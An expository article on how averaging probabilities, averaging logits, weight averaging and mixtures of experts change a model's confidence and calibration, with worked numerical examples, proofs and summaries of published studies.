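# How ensembling and averaging change a model's confidence

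## Confidence, calibration and four ways to combine models

Ensembling combines several machine-learning models, or several parts of one model, into a single predictor. People do it mainly because the combination tends to make fewer mistakes than its members, but ensembling also changes the probabilities assigned to the answers. A classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, and the people or software using its output often treat the largest one as a measure of how far to trust the result. An ensemble can be right more often than any of its members and still give probabilities that are too high or too low.

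### From logits to confidence

Take a network that sorts animal photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For one photograph its last layer produces three raw scores, called logits: 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network answers "cat", and its confidence is 0.665, the probability of its top-ranked answer. A language model does the same calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word), over its whole vocabulary instead of three animals.

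Confidence depends only on the probability of the top answer. Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how spread out the probability is over all the answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and with three answers it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when they are equally likely. For the photograph, it is 0.83.

Language models have a second kind of confidence, the estimate they give in words when a user asks, such as "90% sure". Most users see only this kind. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that the two are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be reliable while its verbal estimates are not, or the reverse.

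### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. It is overconfident if its confidence runs above its accuracy and underconfident if it runs below. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

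ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ the number in bin m. Suppose a classifier has answered 100 questions:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Low | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

ECE is 0.50 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.07. This figure doesn't show that the classifier is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one. It also depends on how the answers are binned. With all 100 answers in a single bin, mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.76, so ECE drops to 0.05 although no prediction has changed. Papers rarely justify their choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so small differences in ECE between papers are hard to interpret.

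*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a real and much worse case. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. The model gave each a probability and then attempted them all. After an audit, 87 remained, of which the model had solved nine. Its mean forecast was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103. Over five bins of 42, 19, 17, 8 and 1 problems, the gaps between mean forecast and success rate were 0.477, 0.568, 0.548, 0.450 and 0.900, which gives an ECE of 0.513. Having the model choose problems it expects to solve invites overestimates, but selection alone hardly accounts for a gap of that size.

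Confidence can rank cases usefully even when its numerical value is badly wrong. In the same forecasts, a solved problem was rated higher than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, and the 17 problems rated 0.75 or above included four of the nine that were solved.

A forecast can also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Suppose it rains on 12 of 40 days. One forecaster says "30%" every morning. Another says "90%" on ten mornings, nine of them before rain, and "10%" on the other thirty, three of them before rain. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) make the general point in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that a system which always outputs the base rates is perfectly calibrated but gives its user no information about the individual case. On finite data, the constant forecast can even appear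 better calibrated than an honest one, because honest forecasts spread over many values and chance shifts the observed frequency in each small bin. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every calibration measure known before the one it proposes had this problem.

Two older scores, log loss and the Brier score, separate the forecasters. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. For the photograph, it is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a fox. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a confidence of 0.665 scores 0.11 when the answer is right and 0.44 when it is wrong. (Some papers sum the squares over all classes, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.) Over the 40 days, the constant forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.21 and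 a log loss of 0.61, while the other forecaster averages 0.09 and 0.33. The mathematics model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got with a confidence of 50% in every answer.

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Each splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part, which measures how well the forecasts separate one outcome from another. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should be used only for diagnosis during development, not for judging a finished system. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration column on every leaderboard. Evaluating an ensemble requires both a proper scoring rule and a calibration measure, because averaging can improve log loss while worsening calibration.

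### Temperature scaling

Calibration is worth diagnosing separately partly because it is easy to fix. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities soften to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. With T = 0.5, they sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. "Cat" stays first in both cases, so accuracy cannot change. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that no other linear adjustment of the logits preserves the top class in general. They also give a short proof that a classifier's entropy rises with temperature. In the example, it rises from 0.83 at T = 1 to 1.02 at T = 2.

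Practitioners choose T by minimising log loss on held-out examples with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the minimum, the average log loss equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the loss we would expect if the predicted probabilities were correct. The method fails if the held-out set is so small that the model makes no errors on it. Log loss then keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, which pushes every confidence towards 100%.

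*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the method cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But a single temperature can't always correct every bin. In the toy table above, a temperature high enough to correct the top bin would make the bottom bin even more underconfident.

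### Four places to combine models

Suppose a second network is given the same photograph and produces logits of 0, 2 and 1. It predicts "dog", also with confidence 0.665. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives 0.378, 0.455 and 0.167, so the pair predicts "dog" with confidence 0.455. Averaging the logits gives 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and after the softmax the pair predicts "dog" with confidence 0.506. The pair's confidence therefore depends on where the averaging happens, and it can also happen at two other places inside the network.

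| Place | Formula | Running cost | Predictions left to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ(x) | k runs for k members | k |
| Logits | softmax(Σᵢ λᵢ zᵢ(x)) | k runs for k members | k |
| Weights | softmax(f(x; Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ)) | one run of one model | 1 |
| Activations | Σᵢ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), over the selected experts i | compute for the selected experts, memory for all | 1 |

In the first three rows x is the input and the λᵢ are non-negative weights that sum to one, usually 1/k each.

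Statisticians call **probability averaging** the linear pool. Its most common form in machine learning is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. In a language model, the average applies to each next token in turn. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) note in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* that an ensemble of N members needs N forward passes, each of which is one run of a network on an input.

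**Logit averaging**, or the logarithmic pool, takes the same compute. It takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one. Some work adds the logits instead, which, as *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) notes, is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Adding rather than averaging never changes the answer, but it can change the confidence considerably. Adding the logits of k members equals averaging them and then applying a temperature of 1/k, so the pair above would again answer "dog" at 0.665, a confidence that doesn't reflect the two networks' disagreement.

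**Weight averaging** combines the models before any input arrives. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) average the parameters θ of several models into a single network f, which takes no more compute to run than one member. The members must be compatible. Theirs all start from the same pre-trained model, and fine-tuning tends to leave such models in the same low-error region of parameter space. Averaging weights would give the same results as averaging logits if a network's logits were a linear function of its parameters. Real networks are not linear, so how closely the two agree has to be measured.

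A **mixture of experts** (MoE) combines sub-networks inside a single model. In each MoE layer, a router uses the internal activations h to select a few of many sub-networks Eᵢ, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights gᵢ. Developers like the design because it lets them enlarge a model without a proportional increase in computation. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 128 routed experts in each MoE layer and uses six per token, so only about 3.3 billion of its 31.7 billion parameters are active at a time. The design saves computation but not memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which computes like a model of 13 billion parameters but needs memory for all 47 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent large MoE model.

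Lotfi and colleagues use "routing" in a different sense, for a method that mixes the weights of small fine-tuned add-ons differently for each input. This is weight averaging with coefficients that depend on the input, and it has no separate expert outputs to add up.

The last column of the table matters to anyone looking for signs of error. *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ensembles, which produce several predictions, from mixtures of experts, which produce one. If one member of an ensemble predicts "cat" and another predicts "dog", an operator who sees both predictions has a warning beyond the averaged confidence. Weight averaging leaves no separate members to compare. The sub-networks in a mixture of experts pass activations to the next layer and never give answers of their own, so an operator can't check whether they disagree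 on the answer. The distinction is not absolute, because the members of an ensemble can themselves be mixtures of experts, as they are in that paper.

### Does the combined confidence match the combined accuracy?

Averaging models' predictions often raises accuracy, while the averaged probabilities are on average no more confident than those of the individual members. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, showed that an ensemble of calibrated members therefore need not be calibrated itself. If the members are overconfident, however, the ensemble may be better calibrated than they are.

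Calibration matters when a model's confidence determines whether a person checks its answer. Guo and colleagues gave the example of a diagnostic network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the current equivalents for language models: passing a hard query to a stronger model, declining to answer, or asking for human review. When confidence is miscalibrated, these rules can fail without anyone noticing. In an audit of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98% in its most confident group of answers but was right about 82% of the time. Anyone who accepted those answers unchecked would expect about two errors in a hundred and get about eighteen. Underconfidence does less damage per case, but it sends reviewers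 many answers that were already right.

Buyers also can't assume that a capable model's confidence is usable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, and five models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among the four options with 25% confidence each time. Their data give only limited support for their further finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, because the two leading models have the same Brier score to three decimals (0.103) and the Brier score measures more than calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families. Anyone combining such models will therefore usually have to measure the calibration of each member as well as that of the combination.

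Evidence on how combining models changes confidence comes from proofs, controlled experiments and observation of combined systems. A proof about averaging holds for any models that meet its assumptions, but it may show only the direction of a change in confidence, not whether the change is large enough to matter. Researchers measure the size of the change in controlled experiments, where they train one set of models, combine them in different ways and compare ECE and log loss on the same test data. These experiments mostly use image classifiers much smaller than today's language models. Studies of combined language models and forecasters are closer to actual use, but their members differ in training data, prompts and how they report confidence, so it is harder to tell how much of the result is due to averaging.

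## What can be proved about averaging probabilities

For any models and any data, a weighted average of the models' probabilities is never more confident than the models are on average. The proof takes one line. Similar short arguments show that the averaged prediction has at least as much entropy as the models have on average, that its log loss is no higher than their average log loss, and that averaging calibrated models produces miscalibrated probabilities.

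### Confidence and entropy

Let pᵢ(a) be the probability that member i gives to answer a. With the weights λᵢ all positive, the average is p̄(a) = Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ(a). Call its top-ranked answer a\*. No member gives a\* more probability than it gives its own top-ranked answer, so

p̄(a\*) = Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ(a\*) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ maxₐ pᵢ(a)

The right-hand side is the members' mean confidence. For the animal photograph, both networks had a confidence of 0.665 and their average had 0.455.

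When every member ranks the same answer first, the averaged prediction's confidence equals the members' mean confidence. For example, if one network gives "cat" 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the averaged prediction gives it 0.75, which is also the mean of their confidences. Averaging therefore lowers confidence below the members' mean only on inputs where they rank different answers first.

Entropy is more sensitive, because it rises whenever the members' probabilities differ at all. The size of the rise comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), which measures how far a distribution q is from p and is zero only when they are the same. Take the divergence of each member from the average, and then the weighted mean of these divergences:

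Σᵢ λᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄) = Σᵢ λᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) ln pᵢ(a) − Σₐ p̄(a) ln p̄(a)

The last term uses the fact that the members' probabilities for a average to p̄(a). The first term on the right is minus the members' mean entropy, and the second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average. Writing H for entropy and rearranging gives

H(p̄) = Σᵢ λᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σᵢ λᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

The final sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of disagreement among distributions. For the photograph, each network's entropy is 0.832 and the divergence is 0.193, so the average has an entropy of 1.025. With k equally weighted members, the divergence can't exceed ln k, so averaging can add at most ln k to the members' mean entropy.

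### Log loss

Lower confidence might be expected to cost the average something in log loss. It doesn't, by Jensen's inequality: for a convex (bowl-shaped) function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. Minus the logarithm is convex, so for the true answer y

−ln p̄(y) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ (−ln pᵢ(y))

If the photograph shows a cat, the two networks' log losses are 0.41 and 2.41, with a mean of 1.41, and the log loss of their averaged probabilities is 0.97. If it shows a dog, the mean loss is 0.91 and the loss of the averaged probabilities is 0.79. For a fox, the figures are 1.91 and 1.79. The loss of the averaged probabilities is no higher than the mean loss on every input, whichever answer is true.

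The comparison is with the members' mean, so the average can still do worse than the best member. On the cat photograph, the first network alone, at 0.41, does much better than the average. An equally weighted average of k members gives the true answer at least 1/k of the probability that any one member gives it, so its log loss is at most ln k above that of the best member, or 0.69 with two members. This limit is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which member to trust.

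### Two calibrated forecasters

An average of forecasts can have a lower log loss than the mean of its members' log losses and still be miscalibrated. Suppose two forecasters predict an event that happens half the time. Each sees a signal that points to the right outcome 80% of the time, and the two signals err independently. Each forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to the outcome their signal points to, so both are perfectly calibrated.

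Both signals are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the forecasters agree in 68% of cases. When they agree, they are right 64/68 = 94.1% of the time.

| Signals | Share of cases | Confidence of the average | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 68% | 0.80 | 94.1% |
| Disagree | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |

A second independent signal that agrees with the first should raise the probability above 0.8, but the mean of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. Each forecaster alone has an expected log loss of 0.500. The average has 0.429, and a combination that gave 0.941 whenever the signals agreed would have 0.374, so averaging achieves a little over half of the available improvement.

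The right answer depends on where the forecasts came from. If the second forecaster had copied the first, their agreement would add no evidence and 0.8 would be correct. Distinguishing these situations requires a record of how often the two forecasters are right or wrong together, because a single pair of forecasts is not enough.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that the arithmetic mean is underconfident when it gives fixed positive weight to at least two different predictions. People sometimes explain this weakness by saying that the mean counts the forecasters' shared information too many times, which the paper calls not entirely accurate. The two-signal example supports this objection, since its forecasters share no information beyond the base rate. Their average is underconfident because it gives too little weight to each forecaster's private information.

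### The general theorem and a proof

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that the example is typical. A weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated whenever at least two forecasts that sometimes differ get positive weight. The average also lacks sharpness, which is the extent to which forecasts spread out towards 0 and 1. Even an average of ideally calibrated members therefore needs recalibration.

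For events that either happen or don't, an identity in Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, gives a short proof and shows how large the effect is. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the forecast probability, and let E stand for the mean over all cases. Their signed score is

D(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The first part is the Brier score. The second, p(1 − p), is the Brier score expected if the forecast probabilities were correct. A positive D therefore means the forecasts do worse than their own probabilities imply, which is overconfidence, and a negative D means underconfidence. D is zero for a calibrated forecaster. It can also be zero for a miscalibrated one, because overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others, but the proof only requires that calibration makes D zero.

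Now write V for the weighted variance of the members' forecasts in a given case, V = Σᵢ λᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)². Expanding the squares gives two equations:

(Y − p̄)² = Σᵢ λᵢ (Y − pᵢ)² − V

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + V

Subtracting the second from the first and taking the mean over all cases gives

D(p̄) = Σᵢ λᵢ D(pᵢ) − 2E[V]

Rahaman and Thiery write the last term as the expected value of Σᵢⱼ λᵢλⱼ (pᵢ − pⱼ)², which is the same quantity with every pair of members counted twice. If the members are calibrated, each D(pᵢ) is zero. If they also differ, E[V] is positive, so D(p̄) is negative and the average cannot be calibrated.

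The two equations also show how averaging can improve forecasts while making them less well calibrated. Disagreement lowers the actual Brier score by V and raises the Brier score implied by the forecasts by the same amount. In the two-signal example, the members differ from their mean by 0.3 in 32% of cases, so E[V] is 0.0288. Averaging therefore lowers the actual Brier score from 0.16 to 0.131 but raises the implied score from 0.16 to 0.189.

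Rahaman and Thiery describe a calibrated rule as one that gives the true probability for every input. Any two such rules would be identical, so a theorem about distinct calibrated rules would apply to no cases. But the proof works with the ordinary definition, which requires only that probabilities match frequencies, because that is enough to make D zero.

The lack of sharpness follows from the same algebra. If the members are calibrated, each member's forecasts have a mean equal to the base rate, and so do the averaged forecasts. The straight line that best predicts the outcome from the average forecast then has a slope of 1 + E[V]/var(p̄), compared with 1 for a calibrated forecast. In the example the slope is 1.47, and when the average is 0.30 above the base rate, the true frequency is 0.44 above it.

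The argument also applies to classifiers with many classes if each member is calibrated for every class, because each class can be treated as a two-way choice between that class and all the others. Most work on neural networks checks calibration only for the top-ranked answer, and that case needs a different result.

### A lower bound on underconfidence

A classifier is globally calibrated if its mean confidence over all inputs equals its overall accuracy, which is a much weaker condition than calibration at every confidence level. Wu and Gales proved that if an ensemble and its members are all globally calibrated, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average.

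The reason is simple bookkeeping. The members' mean confidence equals their mean accuracy, and the ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the members'. Hence

ensemble accuracy − ensemble confidence = gain in accuracy + fall in confidence

where both changes are measured from the members' means. The fall is never negative, so an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident by at least its gain in accuracy. If averaging lifts accuracy from 80% to 84%, mean confidence will be 80% or lower.

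The true gap can be larger than the bound. The average of two forecasters is right 80% of the time, the same as either one alone, because it is no better than a coin-flip when they disagree. Since accuracy doesn't improve, the bound doesn't guarantee any gap, but mean confidence falls to 0.704 and the average is underconfident by 0.096. Adding a third independent forecaster of the same quality raises accuracy to 0.896, because the average follows the majority. Mean confidence is again 0.704, so the gap doubles to 0.192, half from the gain in accuracy and half from the fall in confidence.

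Reviewers who send low-confidence answers to a person care more about particular levels of confidence than about the overall mean. For these levels, Wu and Gales give a finer version of the result, which compares confidence and accuracy only on inputs where the ensemble's confidence is close to a given value. It requires the members to be calibrated on that same set of inputs, as they are when the members and the ensemble all have that confidence on exactly the same inputs. This condition is very restrictive. If every member assigned each probability to each class on the same inputs, the members would make identical predictions, a case Wu and Gales call trivial. The two-signal forecasters don't meet the requirement. Each gives 0.8 on every case and is right 80% of the time overall, but on the cases where the average is also 0.8, each is right 94.1% of the time.

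Without the condition, the average of calibrated forecasters can even be overconfident at some levels. In this constructed example two forecasters give an event 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2:

| The two forecasts | Average | Share of cases | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.5, in either order | 0.65 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 and 0.2, in either order | 0.35 | 37.5% | 0% |
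| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 12.5% | 50% |

Both forecasters are calibrated. When the forecast is 0.8, for instance, the event happens in 25 of every 31.25 cases, or 80%. Their average is underconfident overall, as the bound requires, with a mean confidence of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.875. But its most confident forecasts are right only half the time. Real models are unlikely to show such an extreme pattern, but the example shows that an ensemble can be underconfident across all its predictions and still overconfident in the top bin, so that bin needs a separate check.

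Averaging preserves one weak kind of calibration. Wu and Gales point out that if every member's mean probability for each class matches that class's share of the data, the ensemble's does too. For example, if 10% of the photographs show foxes and each network gives "fox" a mean probability of 10%, the ensemble's mean is also 10%. This doesn't guarantee that the photographs of foxes get higher probabilities than the others.

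### Overconfident members

These results about lost calibration assume calibrated members. Many neural networks are overconfident, and averaging can help by reducing their confidence. In the signed score, overconfident members have a positive mean D, and averaging subtracts 2E[V] from it. The result is zero when the members' disagreement offsets their overconfidence. The average remains overconfident if they disagree less than this and becomes underconfident if they disagree more.

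Averaging removes overconfidence only to the extent that the members make different mistakes, as a change to the two-signal example shows. Suppose each forecaster is still right 80% of the time but now gives 0.94 to the outcome the signal points to, so each is overconfident by 14 percentage points. When they agree, the average is 0.94 and they are right 94.1% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.50 and each outcome is equally likely. The average is therefore almost perfectly calibrated. If both forecasters had seen the same signal, they would always have agreed, and the average would always have been 0.94, but they would have been right only 80% of the time.

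Decision analysts studied averaging in human experts before deep ensembles existed. *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) showed by theoretical argument that a linear combination of well-calibrated experts can only reduce calibration. It also showed, by example and with data from experts in a large risk study, that an equally weighted average of overconfident experts could be better calibrated than the individuals. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that.

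We would expect such a pattern from the binary identity. If every pair of k equally weighted members has the same expected squared difference, the reduction in D is proportional to 1 − 1/k. Two members give half of the largest possible reduction, five give 80% and six give 83%. Adding more members after the sixth can provide at most the remaining 17%. Hora worked with continuous quantities and a different measure of calibration, so only the shape of the curve matches.

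Nothing ensures that the disagreement among an ensemble's members matches their overconfidence. Whether the ensemble ends up overconfident, calibrated or underconfident depends on how its members were trained and how different they are, and only measurement can show which.

### When a combination rule preserves calibration

The theorems rule out a plain average of distinct calibrated members, but not every way of combining them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give a condition that applies to any rule. Let S be the full list of the members' forecasts and let A(S) be the single forecast that the rule makes from them. Suppose the probability of the outcome given the whole list depends on the list only through A(S), so that

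P(Y = 1 | S) = φ(A(S))

for some function φ. Then the combined forecast is calibrated if and only if φ(s) = s for every value s that the rule actually produces.

The supposition is that compressing the list into one number loses nothing relevant to the outcome, whereas the conclusion requires that number to equal the frequency of the event. The paper's own example satisfies the supposition but not the conclusion. Two forecasters each give 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both give 0.25, always happens when both give 0.75, and happens half the time otherwise. Each forecaster is calibrated, but when their average is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the true frequency is 0, 0.5 or 1 respectively. The average has lost no relevant information, so anyone who knew φ could convert it into a perfect combination.

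Recalibrating an average can't restore information lost in the averaging. For example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1. If the event is more common in the second case, no function of the average can reflect that, because its input is 0.5 in both cases. Someone who keeps the separate forecasts can still tell the cases apart.

### Continuous quantities

Forecasts of temperatures, prices or delivery times are distributions over a range of numbers, and there underconfidence takes the form of distributions that are too wide. Let member i's forecast have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and let μ̄ be the weighted mean of the μᵢ. The averaged distribution, called a mixture, has variance

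Σᵢ λᵢ σᵢ² + Σᵢ λᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The variance of a mixture is the mean of its members' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose one forecaster expects a maximum of 18°C tomorrow and another expects 22°C, each with a standard deviation of 2°C. An equally weighted mixture of the two has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and so a standard deviation of about 2.8°C. The second term explains the observation in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) that a linear pool tends towards underconfidence as the individuals' means spread out.

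The extra width from averaging is a fault only if the members' distributions were already wide enough. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) compares width with outcomes using the probability integral transform, which is the probability a forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the forecasts are too wide, outcomes fall too often near the middle of the forecast distributions, and the variance of the transform values is lower.

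The probability integral transform of an averaged forecast is the weighted average of the members' transforms. The variance of a weighted average can't exceed the largest variance among its parts, and is lower unless the parts are perfectly correlated. Averaging distinct calibrated members therefore always gives forecasts that are too wide. This result includes Hora's theorem as a special case and adds the direction of the error. Because averaging widens forecasts, linear pools do well in practice, where the members' distributions are often too narrow.

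### The beta-transformed pool

The average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, so the natural fix is to average first and then move the result closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. Calibrating the members beforehand does not solve the problem, because their average would still be underconfident.

Ranjan and Gneiting proposed passing the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

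p = B(Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ; α, β)

With α = β = 1, the function B leaves the average unchanged. When α and β are equal and above 1, B leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves other probabilities towards 0 or 1. Unequal values also shift the midpoint, which can correct a bias towards one outcome. In the two-signal example, α = β = 3 turns 0.80 into 0.942 and leaves 0.50 unchanged, which is almost exactly the right correction. Adding the two forecasters' logits would give 0.941. In practice, one chooses the weights, α and β together by minimising log loss on past cases.

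For continuous forecasts, the beta-transformed pool applies the same function to the averaged cumulative probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that adjusting the weights of a plain linear pool can't always give it the right width, because averaging members that are all too wide never narrows them enough. The beta-transformed pool can always reach the right width when the forecasts and the outcome have continuous distributions over the same range. This doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts, because width is only one aspect of calibration.

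They tested it on simulated and real data. In the simulation, three forecasters shared one piece of information about the outcome, and each also had one private piece. All three were calibrated by design. The real task was to forecast the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport two days ahead, using eight runs of a weather model that started from different initial conditions. They fitted the pools on 500 cases and tested them on 500 new simulated cases and 559 later days at the airport.

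| Forecast | Simulation: transform variance | Simulation: log loss | Temperature: transform variance | Temperature: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member with the lowest log loss | 0.085 | 1.992 | 0.069 | 2.041 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.922 | 0.057 | 2.010 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.886 | 0.072 | 1.960 |

In both cases the linear pool had a lower log loss than the best single member, even though its forecasts were clearly too wide. The beta transform removed much of the excess width and lowered the log loss further. It removed nearly all of the excess in the simulation. At the airport, the individual forecasts were already somewhat too wide in the test period, and the transformed pool was still too wide.

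The beta function is increasing for any positive α and β, so this repair never changes which of two averages is higher. In the constructed example above, the event happened half the time when the average was 0.80 and every time when it was 0.65. No increasing function can map 0.80 to 0.5 and 0.65 to 1. Temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities, the usual counterpart for classifiers with many classes, can't do so either.

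A recalibration map also has to be estimated from data, and a flexible one can fit noise. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged a logistic regression and a random forest on a public dataset of German loan applicants, then fitted a smooth increasing map on separate data. Recalibration raised the average's log loss on the test set from 0.52 to 0.75. Some recalibration of an average of calibrated members would help, according to the theorem, but a map estimated from limited data may still make the predictions worse.

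## What can be proved about averaging logits

To see why averaging logits gives a rescaled geometric mean of the members' probabilities, write member i's probability for answer a as pᵢ(a) = exp(zᵢ(a)) / Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the sum of its exponentials. The exponential of the averaged logit is then

exp(Σᵢ λᵢ zᵢ(a)) = Πᵢ pᵢ(a)^λᵢ × Πᵢ Sᵢ^λᵢ

The last product is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. That leaves

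p̃(a) = (1/Z) × Πᵢ pᵢ(a)^λᵢ, with Z = Σ_b Πᵢ pᵢ(b)^λᵢ

For the animal photograph, the geometric means of the two networks' probabilities are 0.245 for cat, 0.403 for dog and 0.148 for fox. Their sum, Z, is 0.797. Dividing each mean by Z gives 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186, the same probabilities that come from averaging the logits.

### Log loss

A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. Summing over all the answers therefore shows that Z is at most 1, with equality only when the members give identical probabilities. The log loss on the true answer y is

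−ln p̃(y) = Σᵢ λᵢ (−ln pᵢ(y)) − ln(1/Z)

so it is below the members' mean log loss by ln(1/Z), which is never negative. For the photograph, ln(1/Z) is 0.23.

| True answer | Members' mean log loss | Probabilities averaged | Logits averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.41 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Dog | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Fox | 1.91 | 1.79 | 1.68 |

Neither average is better for every answer. Averaging logits gains 0.23 whichever animal is in the picture, because Z doesn't depend on y, while averaging probabilities gains only 0.12 if the animal is a dog or a fox. No rule can guarantee more than 0.23, because any other set of probabilities gives at least one answer a lower probability than the logit average does, and so gains less when that answer is true. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) offer this as a reason to pair logit averaging with log loss,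 since it guarantees the largest possible advantage over trusting a member picked at random.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat both averages as cases of one method, which combines the members' probabilities for each answer with the power mean ((1/k) Σᵢ pᵢʳ)^(1/r) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Setting r = 1 averages probabilities, and letting r approach 0 averages logits. They proved that the ensemble's log loss never exceeds the members' mean log loss when r is between 0 and 1, and that for every r outside this range some pair of members breaks the guarantee. A very large r keeps the highest probability any member gives to each answer, which can penalize an answer the members agree on. Suppose two networks both give "fox" 0.2, while one gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.1 and the other gives "cat" 0.1 and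 "dog" 0.7. The maxima are 0.2 for "fox" and 0.7 for each of the others, so rescaling lowers "fox" to 0.125. A very negative r keeps the lowest probability, and the guarantee can fail on answers where the members disagree.

### Which average is more confident?

Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60. The average of the probabilities is 0.795. The logits are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, and their mean is 2.50, which converts back to a probability of 0.924. Averaging logits can therefore produce a prediction more confident than the models' average confidence, which averaging probabilities can never do.

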